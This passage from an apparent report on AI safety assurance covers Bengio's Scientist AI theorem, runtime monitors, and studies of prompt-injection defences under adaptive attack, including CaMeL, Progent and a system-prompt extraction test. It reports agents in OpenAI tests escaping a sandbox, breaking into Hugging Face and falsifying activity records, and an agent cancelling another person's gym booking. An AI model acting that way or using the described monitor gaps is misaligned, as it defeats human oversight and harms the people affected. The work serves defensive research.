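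The proposed alternative is a Predictor, a neural network that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Building and using it involves three stages.

First, the developers label each record in their data as either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a proven result, or a note that somebody said something. If an email claims that an invoice is overdue, they record only that the sender wrote this on a certain date. The Predictor then has to weigh all the evidence to estimate whether the invoice really is overdue.

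Next, Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad range of hypotheses and reweighting each by how well it explains the data. They call a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on the starting assumptions and the data, not on the effects those answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if it has too little data.

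Finally, ordinary program code called a scaffold decides what to ask the Predictor and which answers to release. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail by estimating how much releasing each answer would increase the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

The central rule is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of whether it will fail. If the forecast is 2%, they stay calm and the risk is 2%. If it is 99%, they withdraw their money and the risk becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty, so a developer who kept whichever version made the smallest average error in use would choose the one that ruins the bank.

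Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive. The Predictor can still detect that either forecast would be self-fulfilling. The scaffold then chooses between them using an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with less predicted harm.

### What the theorem proves

Even without an incentive to cause harm, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a theorem. At every step *t* of training,

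Pr(the Predictor at step *t* is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The terms have the following meanings:

- **Dangerous** is relative to a harmful event **H**, which the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, **A_safe**, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a rise of 0.1 takes a probability of 1% to about 1.1%. The designers also choose A_safe.
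- The **loss** measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal posterior. A **loss band** is a group of Predictors with nearly the same loss.
- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when chance alone sets the network's weights.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

In the proof, the share of dangerous Predictors within each band starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. If C_bad were instead a billion, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

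Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality and also prove that the ideal posterior is itself consequence-invariant. They do not prove that either number is small, and the case for that rests on less formal arguments.

The argument for R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

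This figure is only an illustration, and it is so small because it treats the misjudgements as independent, which the theorem does not assume. If one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 misjudgements, the share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could also be far more common if the relevant mistakes fall in directions where the loss changes little.

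The argument about C_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses, but a search that found none would not prove the claim.

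The definition of danger also limits the result, because it measures risk by the ideal posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that overlooks it does not count as dangerous. The designers must separately assume or show that the ideal posterior, behind the same guardrail, would itself stay within A_safe. A simpler result, that the system becomes safe in the limit as computation grows, does not depend on the argument about C_bad, but it needs this assumption too.

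The theorem does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, adversarial questions, prompt injection, or interactions between several Predictors. In the terms of the strong claim, it addresses danger from the system S, not from attackers A. Labelling the data may help against some attacks, because it presents an instruction hidden in an email as something somebody wrote rather than as an order to obey. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a reason to expect partial protection but leave the proof to future work. They specify what the labelling must achieve but do not yet provide a finished method for it.

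### Which kinds of continued learning fit the theorem

The theorem applies to a single training run on a fixed dataset. Some ways of updating the Predictor stay within that limit, but others break the rule against selecting it based on its consequences.

| What happens after release | Effect on the theorem's premises |
|---|---|
| The Predictor stays frozen and keeps no memory between questions | They still hold, but the data grow old |
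| Developers record later events as new observations and begin a new run on the larger dataset | They can hold for the new run, which needs its own checks |
| Developers reward answers that please users or lead to good results | They fail |
| Developers try several versions in use and keep the one with the smallest error | They fail, as in the bank example |

The email assistant from earlier would break the premises if it used employees' responses as a reward, updating its weights to produce replies they were more likely to accept. Its developers could instead use a rejection harmlessly as evidence, by recording that an employee rejected a certain draft and including that fact in the data for the next run.

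This rules out much of what companies usually mean by learning from deployment, but still allows frequent retraining. If each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, the chance over a year of daily runs is at most 365 in a million. This limit holds only if every run meets the conditions, including the ban on using deployment results to choose between versions. Bengio and colleagues accept that an outsider cannot easily confirm this from the Predictor's answers, so an auditor would need access to the training process.

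Keeping the Predictor frozen avoids these problems, but then it learns nothing about new attacks. Bengio and colleagues require future events to have the same kinds of causes as past events, much as the laws of physics stay the same. A new fraud can meet this requirement if it exploits the same human habits as an old one. A well-calibrated Predictor that has not seen the fraud should be uncertain, which would lead a cautious guardrail to withhold more answers. But the accuracy argument applies to the questions people typically ask. The Predictor could still be confidently wrong on rare questions, and an attacker would look for those.

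### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Sceptics of formal guarantees point out that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Engineers can prove that a car's software follows its rules, but they have no complete set of rules for how tyres, weather and other drivers behave. The most feared uses of AI are even harder to model because they involve human bodies, minds and societies. Even a perfect set of rules would require accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can take for a whole person, let alone a society.

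Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, agrees that safety has to come from controls outside the neural network. But Worden thinks an adequate world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, because AI can do harm through what people believe and do. Worden also thinks the model's builders can prove things about it only if they build it with conventional software or symbolic AI, not neural networks. Scientist AI does not meet this requirement because its Predictor is a neural network.

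Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that Guaranteed Safe AI replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches reality closely enough, and would rather developers spent the time studying the threats directly. The talk's main example is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal verification tools.

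The last point is a weaker objection to Guaranteed Safe AI than to verifying a neural network directly, because a gatekeeper checks proposed actions against a world model and does not have to analyze the network's weights. The robot's speed limit works this way.

The world model, specification and verifier also correspond to only three of the eight steps of traditional assurance: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. On their own, they do not provide the search for hazards or the validation of the requirements, the steps where the serious aviation failures have begun. But engineers currently cannot verify learned models, so a method that made this possible would be valuable even if the other steps still had to be done.

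In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that assurance has shifted its focus from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe, and that the priority should be the reverse. Guaranteed Safe AI partly fits their advice, since it can leave the AI untrusted and rely on the system around it. Their criticism applies more to Scientist AI because its central claim is about the model.

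Dalrymple and colleagues, who defend guarantees, argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. A tester who declares the robot safe after a thousand drives has also assumed a clean floor, perhaps without realising it.

They also say that a useful model can allow a set of possibilities, all of which the proof must cover, rather than predict exactly what will happen. The warehouse engineers, for example, could assume that obstacles may move in any direction at up to 5 m/s, without predicting what any forklift driver will do. With the same brakes and sensor, the robot could stop in time at speeds of up to about 3.4 m/s. The guarantee would cover far more situations, but the robot would travel little more than half as fast.

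The method stops being practical when a wide safety margin rules out too much. A robot with a wide margin has to drive slowly, but there is no obvious limit on how people may use a general-purpose chatbot's answers, so a model that allowed for every possibility might permit almost no answers.

The remaining option is to choose narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest login systems that nobody can enter without the right credentials, and DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens. Refusing to make sequences on a defined list is much simpler than establishing that a new sequence is harmless, but it protects against less, because a dangerous sequence may not be on the list. Choosing narrower tasks answers the charge that guarantees are impossible, but it means accepting that the most general ones are out of reach for now.

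### Do runtime checks concede the critics' point?

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong. If such signs appear, a simpler backup system should take over and bring the system to a safe state. They propose that a self-driving car follow a full set of rules in the conditions its designers planned for and a smaller set of core rules in all others. A critic may reasonably ask why a system guaranteed to be safe needs monitoring.

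This objection succeeds against a guarantee meant to hold whatever happens, but the certificates in this framework guarantee safety only while the world model holds. With a monitor, the guarantee also includes the claims that the monitor will detect a failure of the model in time and that the backup will then keep the system safe. Engineers can test these claims separately, and they may be much easier to establish than a complete model of the world.

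They are not always easy, however. On the oily floor, a monitor that measures grip only when the robot brakes hard would detect the oil too late, because at 6 m/s the robot needs 15 metres to stop and its sensor may give it only 10. A monitor that detected the oil earlier could slow the robot to 4 m/s, at which it needs only about 7.3 metres. The monitor therefore also depends on assumptions about what it can detect and how quickly.

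Monitoring also helps only with departures from the assumptions that it can detect. The engineers who forgot about forklifts might also forget to monitor for them, although a monitor that compared each obstacle's predicted and actual positions would detect the movement without having to identify the forklift. Many harms from language models give no comparable signal. An answer that gradually misleads someone may look normal throughout, and by the time the harm is visible, it is too late to withdraw the answer.

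The system must also have a safe state to return to. The warehouse robot can stop, but a car on a motorway can't simply switch itself off. Scientist AI's calculations assume that giving no answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding an answer is itself risky.

Using runtime checks therefore means accepting that a proof completed before release is not enough in an open environment, which is a large part of what the critics claim. The proof is still useful, because in the warehouse it establishes which conditions the monitor needs to watch and how much room the robot has when one of them changes.

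### The Predictor inside a larger system

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, have since described a "safety-by-design assurance architecture" in which the Predictor is one of several supervisory components. A scaffold plans and proposes actions. Surrounding software, called a harness, controls which tools, data and network connections the AI can use. Before an important action, the harness gathers evidence from the Predictor, conventional software controls and independent verifiers. It can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

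Suppose an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Other checks determine whether the agent has permission and has identified the right machine. The harness allows the installation only if the results fall within limits that people set in advance.

Lu and Bengio base their case for several layers on incidents from 2026. In one, a personal AI agent found that a gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled another person's place to move its user up a waiting list, and could not restore the place afterwards. A good Predictor might have warned against this, and a booking system that checked permissions would have blocked the cancellation.

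A more serious incident shows how monitoring can fail. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents escaped through a flaw in a package-installation service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had seen some unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but this triggered no safe mode, and OpenAI did not recognise its importance until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July.

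The agents also developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Falsified records can weaken a design that relies on several checks. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in a thousand and fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. But if both rely on the same falsified record, they may fail together, and the second check then adds almost nothing. Lu and Bengio therefore propose monitors that receive copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel that the agent cannot write to.

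This architecture does not turn the theorem about the Predictor into a guarantee about the whole system. Lu and Bengio describe its layers as only partially independent and do not calculate a combined failure rate. They also treat the system's boundary as movable, since an agent that engineers have assured together with its controls can become a component of a larger system, which then needs its own assurance.

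## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

The theorem about the Predictor does not cover jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the evidence on these attacks comes mostly from tests. The results depend heavily on whether the attacks are chosen before or after the attacker can study the defence. Testers usually choose their attacks first, often from published collections, and a developer then shows that a new defence stops them. After release, attackers can study the defence before choosing their attacks.

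### Why a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence

A static evaluation uses attacks that testers fixed in advance. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works, sees what happens to each attempt and revises the next one. The two approaches measure different quantities. If *s(a)* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds against a certain defence, a static evaluation estimates the average over a list of *m* attacks:

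[*s*(a₁) + *s*(a₂) + … + *s*(aₘ)] / *m*.

The strong claim limits the largest value of *s(a)* for any attack that the attackers in the threat model could make.

Suppose a filter for the email assistant stops 999 of 1,000 listed wordings of an attacker's instruction and always misses the other one. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it every time. The list is also a tiny sample of the ways to phrase that instruction, and the developer may have built the filter with the list in mind.

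Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how image-recognition researchers had to relearn this. For about a decade, they published defences against doctored images at leading conferences, and others regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Many developers of defences for language models then went back to testing against fixed lists of prompts that had worked against earlier models.

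### Twelve defences under a second attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences in October 2025. Some add instructions to the prompt. Others train the model on examples of attacks, screen text with a filter, or use a hidden test to detect whether the model has strayed from its task.

The team kept each defence's original test where it could and changed the attacker. It assumed attackers knew the design and had plenty of computing power. For each defence, it chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work, and it ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. It checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

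For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Under adaptive attack, it was above 90% for most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are designed to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. Competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

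There are good reasons to expect real attacks to succeed less often than the attacks in these tests. The team tested whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources needed, and tested each one alone, although companies often combine several. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are facing, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the original near-zero figures still don't show that the defences resist attackers in general, as many readers thought they did. Nasr and colleagues also reject the comparison with cryptography, where an attack may need more computation than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't offer that kind of protection.

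Later measurements showed a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small open models using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted injections. It compared the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack against each defence. On one model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Over both models, the average increase was 15.8 percentage points.

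The static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

He and colleagues also explain why rewording works so well. The defences they tested judge whether incoming text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker writes that text and can change whatever feature the defence inspects while keeping the harmful instruction. Rewording the email doesn't change the user's request, so the team used a varied set of simulated attacks to train a model to check whether its next action follows from that request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. This is encouraging, but the same team built the defence and ran the attacks, so it still needs testing by outside attackers, like those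 who broke the twelve earlier defences.

### What a hundred attempts add

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Anthropic's model, released in November 2025, performed on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for competing models went as high as 92%.

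If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰, or about 38%, in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported figures grow more slowly than this because the attempts are correlated, as some targets are much harder than others. If many attempts against one target have failed, it is probably a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

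A simple model gives almost the same figures. It assumes that 37% of targets resist every attack in the pool and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, so the overall success rate per attempt is again 4.7%.

| Attempts | Reported | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of targets never gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
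| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Other mixtures of easy and hard targets could also explain the 63%. If this one is right, a thousand attempts from the same pool might do no better than a hundred, but an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed against a vulnerable target. A customer cannot easily tell whether its own system is vulnerable.

The pool of attacks was fixed. Anthropic said Gray Swan chose attacks that expert testers had refined against various leading models and that worked on more than one of them. Nobody tailored them to Opus 4.5, and Anthropic warned that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

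Some later accounts attribute these figures to Shade, an adaptive tool that Gray Swan also makes. Anthropic's results for Shade in coding tasks were separate and much lower. Shade succeeded 0.3% to 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% of the time with 200 attempts, depending on whether the model reasoned at length before answering.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If an attack worked 0.2% of the time, an attacker who sent it to 10,000 email assistants could expect about 20 successes. Assistants built on the same model may resist or fail together, which would make the number of successes vary more but leave the average unchanged.

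### Newer models and harder tests

By July 2026, when Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 5, it had retired the benchmark behind the 63% figure because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Gray Swan developed the replacement with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent chance of success, the figure within fifteen attempts would have been about 38%, so some targets were again much harder than others.

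Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In these results, both models reasoned at length before acting.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, share of all attempts that succeeded | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts each | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Web browsing without safeguards, scenarios broken within 10 attempts each | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
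| Web browsing with the strongest safeguards | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

This large improvement counts against any claim that training cannot make models more resistant. The coding results also depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Only about 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke almost a third of the scenarios. When extra software checked incoming material for injections, the number fell to four.

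The coding attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, but not against Opus 5. A programme that pays outsiders to attack the model directly was still in preparation.

A perfect score on such tests can be short-lived. Anthropic found that none of Shade's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, even with 200 attempts, when the model reasoned at length while operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. It released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and VentureBeat reported that attacks on an agent using that model to operate a computer in the same way succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The attacks may have improved, so the newer model was not necessarily weaker.

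The absence of failures in the browsing test is more impressive because the attacks came from professional testers and Anthropic had kept the scenarios out of training. Even so, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% per scenario, at 95% confidence. That limit may not hold against real attackers, because they choose their scenarios.

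The safeguards in that test, which Anthropic calls "auto mode", combine checks on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. They made a particularly large difference for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, which failed in 71 scenarios without them and in none with them. Much of the protection therefore came from outside the model doing the task. But the classifier is also a learned model, and an attacker may be able to mislead it too. Some theorists argue that no filter could recognise every harmful input.

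### Moving the decision outside the model

The case for secure by design is strongest when designers accept that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and therefore make sure that it cannot do much harm however it is deceived.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Developers solved that problem by changing how programs build database commands, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The program fixes the structure of each command first and then inserts the visitor's text as data, which the database never treats as a command.

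A language model does not separate instructions from data, so Narisetty and colleagues conclude that designers have to enforce that separation outside the model. They trace the tools for doing so to computer security research of the 1970s.

- A **reference monitor**, the program that checks every action, must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify.
- **Least privilege** means giving each component only the permissions it needs for its current task.
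- **Provenance labels** record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. A program copies the labels to anything it derives from that data, and the monitor can then stop material from an untrusted source from authorising a sensitive action.

Suppose an employee tells the email assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to a manager. The email contains a hidden request for a confidential contract. A design that uses all of these tools would handle the task as follows.

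1. Before opening the email, a planner turns the employee's request into three steps: read the email, summarise it and send the summary to the manager. The planner has seen nothing from outside the company.
2. The monitor grants permission for those steps only. The assistant can read the inbox and write to the manager, but it cannot open the contracts folder.
3. The assistant reads the email. The monitor labels the text "untrusted", and the summary inherits the label.
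4. The hidden text misleads the model, which tries to open the contract and send it to an outside address.
5. The monitor refuses to open the folder because the task does not include that permission. If the contract had already been in the assistant's memory, the monitor would still refuse to send it, because the address came from an untrusted email and the contract's label allows only employees to receive it.
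6. The model then sends the summary to the manager. The monitor allows this because the address came from the employee, even though the text of the summary came from outside.

The monitor does not need to recognise the hidden text as an attack, so rewording the text does not by itself help the attacker. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy already permits, get the policy or a label changed, or find a way around the monitor.

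### How these designs have performed

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works much like this example. It keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans the task, and ordinary program code tracks the labels. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It had to process nearly three times as much text. The protection may be worth losing one task in twelve when an agent can move money.

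Progent, by Shi and colleagues, is easier to add to an existing agent. It places a rule-checking layer between the agent and its tools. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Both results come from fixed attacks, the method that made the twelve earlier defences look strong. Progent's developers had also tried some adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent test, also using adaptive attacks.

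Their attack was aimed at Progent's most vulnerable part. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them for each task and can loosen them as the agent reads new material. The attack tried to persuade that model to permit the harmful action. On average over three runs, this was the result:

| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
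|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but this is modest evidence. The team used one small open model, eight user tasks per application and one template for the adaptive attack. The email and calendar tasks don't test Progent, because even without it the model answered the user's question and ignored the injections. Excluding those tasks, the average attack success rate is about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

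Oddly, an attack designed to beat Progent did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells agent-security tools, suggest that disguising the request made the agent itself less likely to act on it. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not try attacks that use only permitted actions, or attacks optimised with full access to the model.

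With Progent in this test, the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the number of calls to the language model rose about 15-fold. The small model was also writing the rules, so the drop in completed tasks might have been smaller with a stronger one.

A simpler external check also did well in April 2026. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round to extract them and learned from the replies.

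After 25 rounds of attack, several of the defences still looked fairly good. The team then continued for up to 500 rounds, and the attacker eventually reached at least 90% of the maximum leak score against every defence that lacked an output filter. A screen on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, written security rules lasted 49, and a scheme that gave the developer's instructions priority over the user's lasted 247. The longest-lasting of these defences, which repeated the security rules at the start and end of the instructions, failed in round 277. The attacker usually made little progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly, so a short test would have missed these failures.

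Only an output filter and a combination of defences that included it had no recorded leaks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. The researchers tested each configuration in three runs of 500 rounds, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six such runs would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced small leaks.

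Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, conclude that application code has to enforce security boundaries. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that the location of a check matters less if nobody can say exactly what it should block. The input screen and the output filter both sat outside the model that held the secrets, but the input screen was the first defence to fail. It had to catch requests phrased in countless ways, whereas the output filter only had to look for a short, known list of secrets.

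The perfect score is also partly due to how the team measured leaks. Both the filter and the scoring program searched replies for exact pieces of text. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the leak could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss such leaks, and they did not test conversations of several messages. The safest solution, which they also recommend, is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions.

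### What an external check can miss

Provenance labels are only as reliable as the program that assigns them. Most designs label whatever the user types as trusted, but an employee may paste in a paragraph from a stranger's email, which the monitor would then treat as the employee's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also describe a system called FIDES, in which text counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They think none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to assign the labels.

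Some tasks require the agent to act on what an outsider wrote. If the employee asks the assistant to put any meeting requests in the calendar, the date, time and guests have to come from the email. Several designs require the user to approve such actions. That works for occasional payments, but people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

A monitor that checks only actions does not stop harmful text. In the example above, the hidden instruction could have told the model to write in the summary that the supplier's bank details had changed. The monitor would have let the summary go to the manager, as the employee had asked, and the manager might then have paid a criminal. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from what the system is meant to prevent.

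Information can also escape through side channels. For example, an assistant might stop with an error only when a certain record exists. An outsider could then learn whether the record exists, without receiving it, by noticing whether a reply arrives. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general type against their own system. Closing them would require tracking how secrets influence every decision the program makes, which would make the monitor larger and harder to verify.

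All of these designs have to balance security against usefulness, because the monitor can stop any attack if it blocks enough legitimate work. An attack success rate is therefore not enough to judge a design unless the developer also publishes the share of tasks completed.

### A proof that states its scope

In November 2026 a computer scientist at the University of Surrey published *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), which gives definitions and proofs that cover some of these designs. The paper starts with the difficulty of defining property P. A rule that an outsider must learn nothing about the user's data would be too strict, since a calendar assistant has to tell people when the user is free. A rule that the model must never follow an outsider's instruction is also a poor fit, because following one does not always reveal anything extra. For example, a hidden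 instruction might make the assistant send the calendar to someone who could have had it by requesting a meeting.

Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Call two possible values of a secret "distinguishable" if some message from the attacker would produce visibly different results for them. The real agent is relatively secure if

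pairs distinguishable in the real agent ⊆ pairs distinguishable in the reference agent.

Injection must not let an attacker distinguish any two secrets that they couldn't distinguish through ordinary use of the agent. The calendar assistant meets this condition when a hidden instruction tells it to send the calendar. It fails if it also holds a password-reset code and a hidden instruction can make it send that code, because the reference agent would never send the code to anybody.

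When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor puts up a "fence" by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could use. Dongol's main result is a proof that any plan is then relatively secure, under conditions that closely match the parts of the strong claim.

| Part of the claim | What the fence theorem covers |
|---|---|
| System S | An agent that fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, with almost any behaviour by the model, provided that each injection triggers a single action and its timing does not depend on secrets |
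| Conditions E | Seven assumptions, including that every action and every piece of untrusted text passes through the monitor, and that a new session clears everything the model retains |
| Attackers A | Anyone who can write the untrusted text and see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing or the monitor's refusals |
| Property P | Injection does not make any further pairs of secrets distinguishable |
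| ε | Zero within these limits, with no estimate of how likely a real system is to stay within them |

The Isabelle proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long. This rules out most mistakes in the reasoning, but it cannot establish that a company's software satisfies the seven assumptions. For example, an agent with an unmonitored web browser would not satisfy all seven.

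Dongol also lists what the theory leaves out. It concerns leaks, so it does not cover an injection that deletes files or pays a false invoice without revealing anything. It also excludes side channels that are not in the attacker model, multi-agent systems, and agents whose model chooses each action as it goes. Many general-purpose agents work this last way.

The definition also ignores how many guesses an attacker needs to tell secrets apart. Suppose an agent normally tells anyone whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart, so every pair is already distinguishable in the reference agent. The real agent would therefore still count as relatively secure if an injection made it send the PIN itself, even though one ordinary guess would usually rule out only one PIN in 10,000. As with the Wi-Fi proof, the property can hold without giving users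 all the protection they need.

Small design choices can decide whether an agent meets even this definition. Dongol works through 25 example agents, proving some secure and others insecure. If a plan withdraws the sending tool only after the agent has read an untrusted email, an injected instruction can use the tool before it is withdrawn. Approval has a similar weakness if the user's click permits the next email, whatever it contains. The model can use that permission to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted.

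The reference monitor that the company added to its email assistant in January needs to tie each click to one exact email, including its recipient, text and attachments. Even then, an attacker who can measure when replies arrive may learn whether a guess about a secret was right. The design is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages and their order.

The fence would still work after some of the changes to that assistant between January and December. Neither new wordings from attackers nor a new model that meets the theorem's conditions would weaken it. The company would need to add the link to the invoicing system to the list of tools that the monitor withdraws. The saved notes are a greater problem, because an instruction from one email could return in a later session, after the monitor has restored the tools. Once the company wants the assistant to read and answer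 mail without approval, the fence no longer suits the task, because it would withdraw the sending tool as soon as the assistant opened the first message.

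## Whether a fixed set of rules can ever be complete

Dongol's fence protects an agent without having to recognise malicious text, whereas most chatbot guardrails have to recognise it, and attackers keep finding prompts that they miss. Several researchers have tried to prove that no fixed set of rules can catch every harmful prompt or approve every safe program. Their theorems rest on very different assumptions, and some of the conclusions go further than the proofs support.

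### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules that a machine could apply, if it is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, extends this result to AI guardrails. In June NIST, where Vassilev works, presented the paper as a proof that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules. NIST concluded that organisations should replace "one and done" security with continual monitoring and updates.

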